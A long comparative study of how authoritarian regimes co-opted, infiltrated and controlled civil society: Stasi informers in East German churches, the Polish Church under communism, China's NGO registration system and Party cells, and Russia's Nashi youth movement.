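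Church protection had limits. Lothar Rochau, a deacon in Halle, ran youth work that drew police attention. In March 1983 his church district ended his employment after long internal arguments, and the state arrested him that year. *Stasi-Überwachung der Evangelischen Kirche der Kirchenprovinz Sachsen* (Schultze 1996), a report for the regional church in Magdeburg, denies that the state caused the dismissal, but shows that informers told it how badly his relationship with his employer had broken down. Officials could therefore judge when it was safe to act. They had less success against Hans-Jochen Tschiche, the outspoken head of a church academy. The regional church's leaders advised him to change jobs, but his academy's board kept him on.

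### How far the Stasi got inside

In autumn 1989 the Stasi division responsible for churches, culture and the opposition had 461 staff at headquarters and almost 1,000 in the districts, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Joachim Wiegand, who led its church department, summed up the policy to the journalist Elisabeth Braw: "Let them pray, let them sing, but they shouldn't do politics." Braw writes in *The Stasi's Cold War Espionage Campaign Inside the Church* (History News Network) that his officers looked for pastors who felt passed over for promotion or wanted to travel abroad.

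Church lawyers were especially useful to the Stasi because they dealt with the state and knew what bishops were planning. The Stasi-Mediathek names Gerhard Lotz, a senior church lawyer in Thuringia, as an informer from 1955. In Magdeburg the Stasi planted one of its own officers, Detlev Hammer, who joined the church administration as a lawyer in 1974 and rose to its governing board. Wolfgang Schnur, who defended conscientious objectors and dissidents in court, informed on his clients for years. The Stasi kept a file on Manfred Stolpe, the most prominent church administrator, as an informer. He acknowledged meeting officers secretly but said he had acted for the Church.

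Schultze reports that of 2,078 Magdeburg church workers and synod members checked by 1995, the Stasi had registered 56 as informers. A review committee cleared 39 of them, leaving 17, or 0.8 per cent. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports about 189,000 informers in 1989, or roughly one East German in a hundred, so the church's rate was no higher than that of the whole population. But the church figure leaves out people who had already left, including Hammer, and the committee was judging its own colleagues. The informers' positions also matter more than the average. Few of them taught in church colleges, while several worked in the regional headquarters. In Berlin, informers often belonged to the committed core of opposition groups.

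Five Stasi officers ran an operation at a regional synod in Halle in November 1980, soon after the strikes in Poland. They used two planted church officials, one of them Hammer, along with at least seven other informers and listening devices. Most of the synod was open to the public, and state officials attended as guests and received its papers. The officers later reported that the synod had avoided open provocation, but they attributed this to tactics rather than loyalty. Schultze finds that the Stasi kept concluding in later plans that the work needed still more effort.

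### Leipzig, autumn 1989

From 1982, the Nikolaikirche in central Leipzig held prayers for peace every Monday at five o'clock. Opposition groups helped to lead them, and people who had applied to emigrate began to attend. In August 1988, under pressure from officials, the church superintendent stopped the groups from running the prayers in an attempt to keep politics out of the service, so the groups spoke in the square outside instead.

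In the summer of 1989, thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary. In September, the Protestant leaders wrote to Honecker asking for an open dialogue about why people were leaving, and pastors read the letter to their congregations. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi chief in Gera, in the south, ordered his staff to prevent the readings by covert means. In Leipzig, the crowd after Monday prayers grew from about a thousand on 4 September to perhaps 20,000 on 2 October.

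On 9 October the authorities assembled police, troops and factory militia, and sent several hundred Party members to occupy the pews of the Nikolaikirche. Three other churches also held prayers. The conductor Kurt Masur and five other men, three of them local Party secretaries, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers. About 70,000 people then marched around the centre, and the security forces let them pass. One of the men who joined Masur's appeal, the theologian Peter Zimmermann, turned out to have been a Stasi informer.

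A year later, sociologists surveyed a representative sample of Leipzig residents about the protests. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (Opp and Gern 1993) found that political discontent strongly affected whether people joined, provided they thought their participation could make a difference. Expecting repression had no effect on whether they joined. Opposition groups did little to mobilize the population, and people mostly joined through friends. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern), which draws on 1,300 interviews, adds that political rather than economic discontent mattered.

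Opp and Gern attribute the lack of organizers to what they call spontaneous coordination, in which discontented people went where and when they expected to find others. The Monday prayers had made the square outside the Nikolaikirche such a place. This also explains why informers could not stop the protests. The Stasi knew a great deal about the 2,500 people in the groups, but its agents could not report on decisions that friends made over dinner, and the march in Leipzig alone was nearly thirty times as large as the groups' membership.

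The finding that fear of repression was irrelevant may be unreliable, because by autumn 1990 everyone knew that the police had not fired, and people may have remembered being braver than they were. Lohmann, a political scientist who reviewed the book, considers the survey data inadequate and says the book overlooks better theories of collective action. The finding that friends were important is more believable, because people are more likely to remember whom they went with than how frightened they were.

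### The Polish Church after Wyszyński's release

The government released Cardinal Wyszyński in October 1956 after three years in detention. He and the new Party leadership then reached a compromise under which the Church proposed bishops and the government could veto them. The veto gave the government only crude control over appointments. In 1963 officials reportedly turned down several candidates for archbishop of Kraków before accepting Karol Wojtyła, whom they took for a harmless intellectual. He became Pope John Paul II in 1978.

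The state also had a rival Catholic charity. In 1950 the government took over Caritas, the Church's relief organization, and turned it into an association for priests who cooperated with the government. Hlebowicz reports in *From Pilgrimage to Pilgrimage* that the association still ran 210 care homes and schools with 7,200 staff in 1989. But unlike similar movements in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, it never captured important church posts or split the clergy for long.

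After the government imposed martial law in December 1981, parishes distributed Western food and clothing and gave Solidarity's supporters somewhere to meet. St Bridget's in Gdańsk regularly hosted the union's leader, Lech Wałęsa, and his advisers. Wyszyński's successor, Cardinal Józef Glemp, was much cooler toward the union. On the first day of martial law he urged Poles not to fight one another, and in September 1983 he said, "We must abandon the word 'Solidarity'." He wanted to replace the union with structures under the bishops' patronage. Jocher (2015) notes that historians disagree about the Church's role under martial law, and that some argue its mediation helped stabilize relations between the state and society.

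Father Jerzy Popiełuszko, a chaplain to Warsaw steelworkers, drew thousands of people to his monthly Masses for the Homeland. On 19 October 1984, three officers from the secret police department that dealt with the Church kidnapped and killed him. Hundreds of thousands came to his funeral. The government tried the three men and a superior, and all four went to prison, which was rare for secret policemen in a communist state. The killing showed that the Church could not protect a priest, but it also made his parish a place of pilgrimage for the opposition.

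In June 1987, John Paul II told workers in Gdańsk that there could be no programme of struggle beyond Solidarity's. Hlebowicz credits this visit with changing the bishops' policy. They began to mediate between the government and the union, and Glemp refused offers to join reforms that left Solidarity out.

### The talks of 1989 and the fall in approval

Church representatives attended all the important talks from August 1988. Their presence gave Solidarity some protection against the charge of selling out, and the communists wanted the bishops to guarantee any deal. Bishop Tadeusz Gocłowski of Gdańsk later described himself and his colleague as witnesses who spoke only when someone misstated an earlier agreement. The Church also had its own interests. On 17 May 1989, less than three weeks before the partly free election, parliament gave it legal personality and the right to run broadcasting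 stations, and opened the way for the return of property.

The government expected neutrality in exchange, but parish priests collected signatures and money for Solidarity's candidates. The Warsaw police reported that the opposition was campaigning in about 70 per cent of the religious buildings in the city and its province. A government negotiator warned the bishops of "very sad consequences", but Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest. Three politically active priests died that year in suspicious circumstances. Hlebowicz, who works for the state institute that holds the police archives, thinks the secret police were probably involved, though no court has established this.

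In November 1989 almost 90 per cent of Poles told the polling centre CBOS that the Church served society well. By the end of 1992 only 46 per cent approved of its activities. In the meantime, the Church had brought religious instruction back into schools, which at least 69 per cent of Poles accepted in some form. It had also campaigned to ban abortion, which almost 60 per cent wanted to keep legal. Some bishops supported particular parties. The bishops also backed the government's economic reforms and called strikes dangerous, although many workers remembered sermons about their right to strike.

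Hlebowicz argues that churches were full in the 1980s partly because they were the only free space. The Church's fall in approval fits this argument, since by 1992 Poles had parties, newspapers and unions to choose from. But the economy was also in deep trouble, and the polls cannot show how much approval the Church would have lost in better times.

### Priests in the Polish police files

The estimate that about a tenth of Poland's clergy informed is an average. According to Catholic Review's *Polish institute publishes book showing police tracking of Wojtyla*, the police recruited a larger share in some dioceses in the 1980s. The magazine *America* reports, based on police statistics, that 10 to 15 per cent of priests were listed as agents at some time in forty years. That range is not directly comparable with the 0.8 per cent in Magdeburg, which counts only serving staff whom a committee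 judged to have done wrong.

Being on the list could mean very little. Some people signed a promise to report on a foreign trip because they could not get a passport otherwise. One priest informed on others in return for building materials for a church. The Catholic journalist Krzysztof Kozłowski, who became interior minister in 1990, talked to the police and then told his colleagues at *Tygodnik Powszechny* what the police had asked, so they learned what was worrying the government.

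Stanisław Wielgus resigned as archbishop of Warsaw in January 2007, just before his installation Mass, after a newspaper published documents from his police file. His contacts with the police had begun in 1973, when he won a fellowship to study in Munich. He admitted signing an agreement to report on his foreign travel and lying about it, but specialists who examined the file found records of more than 50 meetings with the police. The file survived because it belonged to foreign intelligence, whereas the last communist interior minister had ordered the church department to destroy its records. In a poll soon afterwards, 72 per cent of Poles wanted the pasts of serving priests checked. The magazine *America* points out that the revelations damaged the Church more after communism than the police had managed to before.

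It is unclear whether this surveillance reduced protest. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, studied 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia and found more Solidarity protests where there were more secret police officers. They suggest that spying made people angry and gave them a reason to prove that they were not informers. Because the police might have sent more officers where they expected trouble, Hager and Krakowski used the location of priests recruited around 1950 to predict where officers would be. They reasoned that the Church had decided where these priests served, so the priests' locations were unrelated to later protest.

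Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected an error that had inflated this part of the result. With the same control variables applied properly, the estimated effect fell from 0.154 standard deviations to 0.038, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method also conflicts with *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations*, which found that recruitment succeeded where the Church was weak and changed churchgoers' politics directly. If that is right, recruited priests could have affected protest without any police officer nearby. Police and protest are still correlated, but the correlation does not show which caused the other.

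### Did toleration backfire?

Tolerating the churches probably helped the opposition in both countries. Each government allowed one large institution that it did not run to keep operating, and its opponents used it. East Germany's opposition groups would have found it hard to survive for a decade without parish rooms, and Solidarity could not have assembled an election campaign in two months without parish networks.

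The churches may instead have kept protest small, moderate and late. Church leaders in Dresden and Leipzig moved or restrained activists, and Glemp tried to end Solidarity while it was still illegal. Braw believes that East Germany's protests would have gained strength much earlier without the pastors who worked for the Stasi. Her main source is Wiegand, who had a strong motive to believe his department was effective, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

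These two readings apply best to different years. Until the late 1980s a larger opposition would probably have met force, from Soviet troops if necessary, so church restraint harmed the opposition less than it might seem. Once Mikhail Gorbachev had made Soviet intervention unlikely, the governments faced an opposition with meeting places, experienced speakers and respected mediators. Moderation then became an advantage, because a crowd that came out of a prayer service carrying candles gave the police little excuse to shoot, and Party leaders could negotiate with bishops without admitting defeat.

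The Moscow Patriarchate also had a licence, buildings and foreign contacts, yet it sheltered almost nobody. Control over appointments explains the difference better than popular support or a foreign headquarters. East German synods elected their own bishops and Poland's Church proposed its own, whereas Soviet officials controlled the careers of both bishops and priests. Popular support is not a sufficient explanation because nearly all Poles were Catholic, while Oestreicher put the East German Protestants at no more than a quarter of the population. Nor is a foreign headquarters, since Catholics in Czechoslovakia had the Vatican's support and the state still kept many of their dioceses without bishops.

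A Soviet statute of 1929, in force until 1990, barred parishes from running libraries, study circles or youth meetings. An environmental library like the one at the Zion Church would therefore have been illegal in Moscow even if it had printed nothing.

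## China's mass organizations, NGO registration and Party cells since 1989

In the spring of 1989, students and workers in Beijing founded their own associations without government permission. That October, four months after the army cleared Tiananmen Square, the government issued rules that required nearly every association to register and made registration difficult. The number of registered groups still rose from about 5,000 in 1990 to about 500,000 by the early 2010s, according to political scientist Jessica Teets in *Civil Society in China* (2014). Her research helps explain why officials allowed this growth, and her later work describes what changed under Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in 2012.

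### Women's and youth organizations

The NGO registration rules exempt a few bodies that the Party already runs, which it calls mass organizations. These include the official trade unions, the All-China Women's Federation (founded in 1949) and the Communist Youth League (founded in 1922). The Party chooses the leaders of the Federation and the League, and both have branches throughout the country. They carry Party policy to women and young people and bring complaints back, much as Lenin wanted Soviet unions to do for workers.

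The Women's Federation can campaign in ways that independent groups cannot. It lobbied for years for a law against domestic violence, and the legislature passed one in December 2015. That March, police had detained five young feminists who planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. Their aim was close to the Federation's, but they had organized outside it. The Federation also has to promote whatever the Party wants from women. In 2023 Xi told its new leaders to foster a culture of marriage and childbearing.

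Independent groups often need the Federation's help. Teets (2013), in *Let Many Civil Societies Bloom*, quotes a reproductive health association in Yunnan that relied on a network like the Federation's to visit households and set up discussions. But the director of a Beijing group told her that the official federations had come to see grassroots groups as competitors for money and influence.

The Youth League has more than 70 million members, aged 14 to 28. Ambitious students join because it can lead to a career. The former Party leader Hu Jintao and the former premier Li Keqiang both ran it, and Jérôme Doyon's *Rejuvenating Communism* (2023) describes it as a means of recruiting and promoting young officials. This role made the League a possible power base for Xi's rivals. In 2015 Xi complained that the mass organizations had become bureaucratic and remote from ordinary people, and the following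 year the League's central budget fell by about half.

The League also organizes volunteers, but it competes with groups that citizens organize themselves. *The civic participation in China survey* (Hasmath, Hildebrandt and colleagues 2025) reports on four online surveys in six cities between 2018 and 2024. About two-thirds of respondents had volunteered, in roughly equal numbers through official channels and through citizen-organized groups. The official channels have therefore not crowded out the others, at least among the young, educated city dwellers who dominate the sample. In other research that the paper cites, volunteers complain that state-led events are mostly photo opportunities, which suggests why citizens' groups still attract them. Hasmath and colleagues recommend that the state give the League more power, after a decade in which it lost money and autonomy.

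### Two approvals, and one group per field

All other groups must go through dual registration. The founders first look for a sponsor, which must be a state agency or state-authorized body working in the same field. An environmental group, for example, would approach an environmental bureau. The agency can refuse, and it has good reason to, because it is held responsible for the group's mistakes and gains little if the group succeeds.

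The founders apply, with the sponsor's written approval, to the civil affairs bureau, the office that registers associations. A membership association needs at least 50 individual members, premises, staff and some money. The bureau can still turn it down if a similar group already exists in the same area, and a registered association may not open regional branches. As written, these rules are very close to state corporatism.

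The sponsor and the civil affairs authority both keep monitoring a group after it registers. The Shanghai Civil Affairs Bureau's *上海市民政局（上海市社会组织管理局）关于开展本市社会团体、社会服务机构、基金会2025年度检查和年度报告的公告* (2025) gave sponsors until the end of May 2026 to review their groups' reports for the previous year, and civil affairs authorities until the end of June to reach a conclusion. The bureau's companion notice, *上海市民政局关于开展市级社会组织2025年度检查和年度报告的通知* (2025), lists what the reviews cover, including activities, staff, funding sources and Party work.

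A sponsor can also withdraw its support, as Peking University did in 2010 when it stopped backing a women's legal aid centre that the lawyer Guo Jianmei had run since 1995. The centre carried on under another name until the authorities made it close in 2016.

Many founders avoided the problem by registering their groups as businesses. Song Qinghua wanted to help Beijing neighbourhoods take part in running their own services, but could not get permission to register a civil society group. In 2002 she registered Shining Stone Community Action as a consulting company, and it became a nonprofit only in 2009. Teets notes that local governments worked with it in the meantime. Companies do not get charitable tax relief, however, and officials can easily use their tax affairs against them. In 2009, for example, the authorities imposed a tax penalty of 1.42 million yuan on Gongmeng, a legal aid group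 that had registered as a company.

Others never registered. China had about 400,000 registered groups in 2006, while some estimates put the total, including unregistered ones, as high as eight million. These rough estimates suggest that the rule did not stop most groups from forming. It did keep unregistered groups small and legally vulnerable, because officials could close them at any time without having to show that they had done harm.

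### Why officials wanted the groups

Leaders in countries with free elections and a free press learn about their failures from voters and journalists, but authoritarian leaders have weaker sources. Citizens hide their complaints out of fear, and local officials hide bad news because their promotions depend on good results. A policy can therefore fail for years before national leaders learn of it, sometimes because people riot.

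Teets argues that civil society groups that run clinics or advise migrant workers see which services do not work and can tell officials before people protest. The groups also try out solutions. She calls the resulting arrangement consultative authoritarianism. The state lets fairly independent groups multiply, works with them and listens to some of their advice. But it steers them with rewards such as grants, training and access to policymakers, and with penalties that range from tax charges and long police interviews to closure or arrest.

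How much the state learns from a group depends on how tightly it controls the group. People are less likely to confide in a group they know reports to the authorities, and its staff have the same reasons as officials to leave out bad news. Suppose, as an invented example, that a service is failing in 30 of 100 districts and officials do not know which ones.

| | Independent group | Controlled group |
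|---|---|---|
| Complains in failing districts | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Complains in districts where the service works | 7 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Chance of failure if the group complains | 77 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Chance of failure if the group is silent | 9 per cent | 26 per cent |

A complaint from the controlled group is very credible because the group complains only when things are bad. But officials learn almost nothing when it does not complain. They should still put the chance of failure at 26 per cent, down from 30 per cent, and they miss 24 of the 30 failures. A ruler who wants information therefore has a reason to leave groups some independence, even though independence also makes them more dangerous.

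Authoritarian officials do not always want this kind of information. Democracy and Autocracy's *Lobbying the Autocrat* (2021) summarizes a survey by Marcel Hanegraaff and Iskander De Bruycker of negotiators at seven international conferences. Negotiators from autocracies asked interest groups for technical expertise about as often as those from democracies, but were less likely to ask how much support a policy had. These negotiators may differ from the local officials in Teets's account, who faced the consequences when a policy failed.

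### Four provinces

Between 2006 and 2011, Teets conducted more than 150 interviews with local officials, leaders of grassroots groups and managers of foreign NGOs in Beijing, Jiangsu, Sichuan and Yunnan. She compared officials' accounts with those of the groups they had worked with.

Local officials needed money for public services. Local governments paid for about 70 per cent of public spending in China, against an average of 14 per cent in developing countries, and officials' promotions depended partly on the services they provided. New foreign donors often preferred to fund grassroots groups. A retired health official in Yunnan told Teets that working with such groups brought in funds at little risk, whereas raising fees or selling land caused protests. If a project seemed likely to cause unrest, officials could shut it down.

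In the 1990s the four provinces treated groups very differently. Yunnan let them grow with few restrictions, while Jiangsu kept the tightest control. By the late 2000s Jiangsu had loosened its rules and Yunnan had tightened them. All four had relaxed registration to some degree, held competitions for grants and developed indirect ways to steer groups. Yunnan and Beijing made these changes first.

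Lack of money does not appear to have been the main cause. If it had been, poor Yunnan and Sichuan should have moved towards the new model and rich Beijing and Jiangsu should have kept the old one, but Beijing and Sichuan did not fit this pattern at first. Teets concludes that officials learned from good projects that groups were useful, and from the "colour revolutions" that brought down governments in Georgia and Ukraine that groups could be dangerous. Officials in Sichuan changed their minds when the 2008 earthquake showed them how quickly volunteers could bring help.

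Teets's account of how officials thought is persuasive, but four cases cannot establish what caused the change. Sichuan's officials, for instance, both learned from the earthquake and urgently needed help after it, and either could explain why they changed. Teets also chose places with many registered groups, because officials elsewhere would have had little to learn from. Her findings may not apply to provinces with few groups.

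The Chinese government's treatment of Oxfam is an example of indirect control. The charity had worked with many local governments to fight poverty. When it tried to connect student volunteers with migrant workers, the education ministry told universities in Beijing to stop cooperating. Oxfam ran out of volunteers and closed the programme, but its other projects continued. In Granovetter's terms, officials had cut a link between two groups that might have protested together, without punishing either.

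### Corporatism, consultation or a series of stages

In the 1990s most scholars thought Chinese associations were extensions of the state. Jonathan Unger and Anita Chan, for example, described the system as corporatist, a view that the registration rules still support. Teets's main objection is that several groups now often compete in the same field and place, hire their own staff and design their own projects. The political scientist Jude Howell called the groups' official exclusivity a "facade of monopoly".

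The two accounts partly describe different organizations. Corporatism fits the Women's Federation and the official unions much better than it fits Shining Stone. Connections to the state also still matter. Hui Li's study of Chinese environmental groups, summarized in Democracy and Autocracy, found that GONGOs and groups with a supervising agency had more access to policymakers, while independent groups relied on raising public awareness.

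In *Disruptions as Opportunities*, Taiyi Sun (2023) proposes a three-stage model called interactive authoritarianism. The state first tolerates new groups, even ones that might threaten it. It then differentiates between them, helping some and repressing others. Finally, it writes what it has learned into law. Sun began thinking along these lines in 2014, when officials in Zhejiang told him they were removing crosses from churches to test whether people would obey. Later regulations turned the removals into a general ban on large religious structures outside places of worship.

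Sun's model is better than Teets's at explaining why toleration might end. In 2013 Teets expected Beijing's relatively relaxed approach to become national policy, but Sun was writing ten years later, after stricter laws had followed. Sun doesn't specify how long each stage should last, however, so the model can fit almost any outcome. Zhejiang officials also had a motive to present an unpopular campaign as a clever test, and the province's leaders may simply have disliked the crosses.

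### The tightening under Xi

National policy at first seemed to be going the way Teets expected. In March 2013 the government announced that business associations, scientific bodies, charities and community service groups could register without a sponsor. A month later, a secret Party directive known as Document 9 listed the promotion of civil society among dangerous Western ideas. In 2016 new guidelines interpreted the exemption from sponsorship narrowly.

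That year the legislature passed two laws that treated domestic charities and foreign organizations very differently. The Charity Law, passed in March, gave charities a clearer legal status and let them apply to raise money from the public after two years. A revision in December 2023 cut the wait to one year.

The law on foreign NGOs, passed in April 2016, put the police in charge of them. A foreign NGO that wants an office in China must register with the police and find a supervising unit. One that only wants to run a short project needs a Chinese partner. The police can enter premises, question staff and inspect bank accounts, and the law bans political activity. Several hundred organizations, many of them trade associations, have registered an office. The law made it much harder for small Chinese groups to get the foreign grants that had first made them useful to local officials.

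The Party also requires cells inside the groups. Under rules issued in 2015, any social organization with at least three Party members must form one. Groups with fewer can share a cell, and the Party can send an outside instructor to groups with no Party members. The Party's Organization Department counted 201,000 Party organizations in social organizations at the end of 2025, and said that nearly all the groups that should have one now did. China had about 880,000 registered groups at the end of 2023, down slightly from a peak of about 900,000 in 2021. Fewer than one in four therefore probably has a cell of its own, though shared cells reach more.

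A Party cell, unlike an informer, operates openly. Its members can hear what the group is planning and object early. The cell may also protect the group, because the founder can show officials an active cell as some evidence of loyalty. The count of cells does not distinguish those that take part in decisions from those that exist mainly on paper.

In March 2023 the Party created a Society Work Department to direct this activity. It oversees Party work in business associations, private firms and new kinds of social organization, guides volunteering, and supervises the national office that handles citizens' petitions. In 2025 the department and the Civil Affairs Ministry issued guidance on how social organizations should run their boards, according to CAOSS's *2025年中国慈善领域十大事件*.

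The authorities are still closing unregistered groups. Li (2026), in *打击冒用“全国”等字样命名 去年共取缔各类非法社会组织203个*, reports that they banned 203 in 2025, while another 660 dissolved by themselves or after persuasion from officials. Officials used big data and AI to help find these groups. Zhu (2026), in *上半年各级民政部门累计处置非法社会组织702个*, reports that they dealt with 702 in the first half of 2026. They banned 63, ordered 399 to dissolve, guided 77 towards registration and put 163 on lists of suspects.

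The main targets in both years were private groups that falsely claimed official backing, often by putting "China" or "national" in their names. One called itself the China Low-Altitude Economy Alliance. Their deception is the reverse of the one that worried Naím, in which governments pose as citizens' groups, and it suggests that official status is valuable in China. Because these groups were the main targets, the figures are little help in estimating how many independent campaign groups the state closes.

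### State money

As foreign money became harder to get, government money mattered more. In 2010 Beijing's city government started a grants programme worth 300 million yuan, then about US$44 million. One beneficiary was 1KG More, a network that asked travellers to carry a kilogram of books or school supplies to poor villages. City grants and training let it open offices in Beijing and Guangzhou. From 2012 the central government set aside about 200 million yuan a year for social organizations that provided services. In 2013 it told local governments to buy more services from outside suppliers, including these organizations.

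The central fund would have provided only about 400 yuan per group if divided equally among the half a million groups then registered. Local contracts are therefore the more likely source of dependence, though the share of groups' income they now provide is unclear.

A group can take government money without becoming dependent on the government. Nonprofits in Western Europe got about 56 per cent of their funding from the public sector in the 1990s, according to figures Teets cites, and many still criticized their governments. They could criticize them partly because they had other donors and could go to court. A Chinese group that loses a contract may have no other donors and no recourse to the courts, so it has reason to avoid offending the officials who award contracts.

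Contracts can also change what groups do. Howell's *Shall We Dance?* (2015) found that the state was drawing some labour NGOs into welfare work through contracts while it continued to repress others. In December 2015 police in Guangdong detained staff of several labour groups that had helped workers bargain with employers. A group that had moved from bargaining to running evening classes was safer, but it no longer advocated for its members.

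### Who still gets heard

In *Listening and Learning*, Teets examines whether consultation survived by comparing how groups took part in drafting the Charity Law in 2015 and 2016 with how they took part in its revision, completed in 2023. The study draws on interviews at five organizations in Beijing and Shanghai. Both times, groups sent comments through the legislature's website, met officials privately, held conferences that produced joint reports, and publicized their views in the media.

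During the first round, 15 to 20 groups at a time went through the draft line by line with officials and scholars, mostly to understand it. The second round had more meetings, and participants concentrated on changing particular articles. The well-connected China Foundation Development Forum held seven online meetings in 2023. It later found that the second draft had adopted two of its proposed articles almost word for word.

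The people Teets interviewed thought private meetings and conference reports worked best. Online comments mattered mainly when large numbers of people made the same point, as they did after scandals over online appeals to pay medical bills. Small groups were rarely invited to private meetings. The forum's representative was sceptical about all four methods and said officials accepted only suggestions that fitted what they were already willing to do.

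Teets also counted how often certain topics appeared in the conference reports and in successive drafts of the revision. Public fundraising appeared more often in the drafts as experts pressed for it, and charitable trusts appeared less often after experts stopped discussing them. Word counts can show that both sides were discussing the same subject, but not that the government accepted the experts' position. Officials also influenced the experts, who began to discuss which level of government should supervise charities after officials had raised it.

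Consultation also depends on local officials who are willing to try something new, and they have become more cautious. Teets surveyed local officials in 28 provinces in 2022. *Evaluating the Impact of Xi's “Responsive Government” Reforms on Policy Deliberation* reports 1,425 respondents, while *Paralysis versus Obedience* (Teets 2024) reports 1,500 for what appears to be the same survey. Of these, 59 per cent said they were very likely to try a new policy with a 70 per cent chance of success, down from 74 per cent in 2017. The officials surveyed spent about 16 hours a week writing reports for their superiors.

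When asked about a central policy they knew would harm their area, 38 per cent of the officials said they would carry it out in full, 46 per cent said they would try to adjust it, and 16 per cent said they would try to avoid full implementation. Their main reason for hesitating was the prospect of public discontent. These answers suggest that officials now have less reason to risk working with an outside group, although the questions were about policy in general, not about working with NGOs.

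Xi's government prefers to hear from people individually, through online comments, petitions and invited experts. Jiang, Meng and Zhang (2019) analysed more than 900,000 petitions on a major Chinese website and found that the petitions led governments to put more emphasis on social welfare. Many petitions concerned the problems of poorer people and came from less developed rural and suburban areas. Foundations in Beijing and Shanghai may not know those problems well, so in some respects individual feedback is more representative than consultation with groups.

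Individual feedback has therefore reduced the state's need for groups without replacing them. Petitions reveal problems well, but petitioners never meet, so they cannot compare experiences or agree on a remedy as the foundations did in 2023. This isolation also suits a government that fears organization. The public, too, seems to see less need for groups. In surveys by Hasmath and colleagues, opinion on whether the government needed social organizations' help in disasters changed little between 2018 and 2022, but by 2024 noticeably fewer people thought it needed their help. The government's performance may have impressed people, or they may have grown used to seeing it act alone.

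## Russia's youth movements, state grants and foreign-agent laws since 2005

Between November 2003 and March 2005, crowds protesting against disputed elections brought down the governments of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. These "colour revolutions" worried Russia's leaders. Independent groups had checked the vote counts, youth movements had helped to fill the streets in Georgia and Ukraine, and some of these groups had taken Western money. Russian officials concluded that Western governments had engineered the revolutions through the groups they funded. President Vladimir Putin had already complained in May 2004 that some Russian NGOs cared mainly about getting money from foreign foundations. A decade later, he called the revolutions a "lesson and warning" (Tetrault-Farber, 2015).

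In 2000 alone, George Soros's Open Society Institute gave more than $56 million to Russian NGOs, universities and other civic organizations, according to figures that Hemment (2012) cites in *Nashi, Youth Voluntarism, and Potemkin NGOs*. But foreign money may not have caused the revolutions. A comparative study by Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik, which Schwenck cites in a review of Hemment's later book, found that protest and citizens' networks mattered more than sponsorship.

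The Kremlin also faced opposition at home. In January 2005 pensioners across Russia protested when the government replaced free services with small cash payments, and new opposition youth groups appeared that spring, including Walking Without Putin. Horvath argues in *Putin's Preventive Counter-Revolution* that the government was reacting to this domestic threat, although it talked of Western plots.

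### Nashi on the streets

Nashi ("Ours") was part of that reaction. Vasily Yakemenko, who had run an earlier pro-Putin youth group, launched it in March 2005 with the support of Vladislav Surkov, a senior Kremlin aide. Yakemenko later said, "For many years, my task was to prevent an Orange Revolution" like Ukraine's (Earle, 2013, *Kremlin Backs Youth Politics With Reformed Nashi*).

Nashi said it was funded by private donations. But Atwal and Bacon's *The youth movement Nashi* notes that Yakemenko said in 2005 that the Kremlin's support helped persuade businessmen to give, and that in 2012 he did not deny reports that Nashi had received about 200 million roubles ($6 million) in government grants in 2010. The paper also describes the movement's rallies, the first of which drew about 50,000 people in Moscow in May 2005. A local leader, or "commissar", told Hemment that the cause hardly mattered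 and that the point of a rally was to show Nashi could gather so many people.

Nashi also harassed individuals. Activists followed the British ambassador, Anthony Brenton, for a year and a half after he spoke at an opposition conference in 2006. In 2007 they besieged the Estonian embassy over the relocation of a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. An offshoot patrolled the streets with the police, and a Moscow law allowed its members to use force as a last resort. In 2009 Nashi campaigned against the journalist Alexander Podrabinek so aggressively that the Kremlin's own human rights council condemned the campaign. The council's head, Ella Pamfilova, resigned the following year after continued pressure from Nashi.

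In 2009 Anna Bukovskaya, a Nashi activist in St Petersburg, said publicly that she had coordinated about 30 paid informants inside opposition groups.

Every summer Nashi held a camp at Lake Seliger, north-west of Moscow. At first only its own activists could attend, and they heard lectures on subjects such as the dangers of colour revolutions. From 2009 the camp accepted applicants from any civic group and gave more time to business projects. In 2013 Silvan (2014) attended a week designed for young people from Russian NGOs and political groups. By then the camp served to channel young activists as well as indoctrinate them, because those with ideas could meet officials and sponsors there.

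### What members wanted

For *State-managed Youth Participation in Russia*, Krivonos went to the Seliger camp and to rallies, and interviewed ten activists aged 19 to 23. The activists described free travel, new friends and the chance of a career. On a bus to a pro-Putin rally in March 2012, one man said he would otherwise have stayed at home watching football. Another, who had made 160 films about war veterans, explained that anyone could pick a social problem, take a project to Seliger, win a grant and start to make a name. But he also believed in the cause, and said Nashi's manifesto reminded him of the history textbook he had loved at school.

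Ten interviews, mostly with people who had done well in the movement, cannot show how common each motive was. But if many members resembled the man on the bus, Nashi mainly mobilized people who would otherwise have done nothing, and took few recruits from the opposition. Hemment's fieldwork in the city of Tver is consistent with this. She found that Nashi appealed to ambitious provincial students who lacked connections, and that many were more sceptical of it than outsiders assumed. An internship in the regional administration left one commissar more disenchanted with officials.

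Other scholars objected to this sympathetic treatment. Launer, Williams and Young (2013), in *Letters*, called Nashi a group of street thugs and said it was dishonest to describe it as a kind of NGO. Hemment replied that she was studying what such organizations did, and that American donors' funding rules had themselves encouraged government-run NGOs in the region. Schwenck accepts that members thought for themselves but argues that Hemment's book plays down the vigilante patrols that grew out of Nashi, which often seemed to choose their targets by ethnicity. The two views are compatible, since members who joined for the free trips could still help intimidate a journalist.

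### The leaked emails and the end of Nashi

In early 2012 hackers published hundreds of emails that they said came from Yakemenko, the spokeswoman Kristina Potupchik and other activists. According to the Taipei Times (2012), one email recorded a payment of 600,000 roubles for 200 pro-Putin comments on news websites, or about $100 a comment. Another put the cost of favourable tabloid articles about the camp at 10 million roubles. In St Petersburg, ten activists used 50 blog accounts and 50 Twitter accounts to post more than 1,200 comments in a month. One activist sent Potupchik a list of 168 "enemies", most of them writers, journalists and human rights campaigners.

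The Korea Times (2012) reports that Potupchik would not say whether the emails were genuine, though she appeared to admit that someone had hacked her computer. Two analysts told Earle (2012, *Youth Group Leader in Leak Scandal*) that they were authentic. If so, they show that Nashi paid to simulate public support it could not attract. In one message, Yakemenko conceded that Nashi's image was too poor for it to take on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

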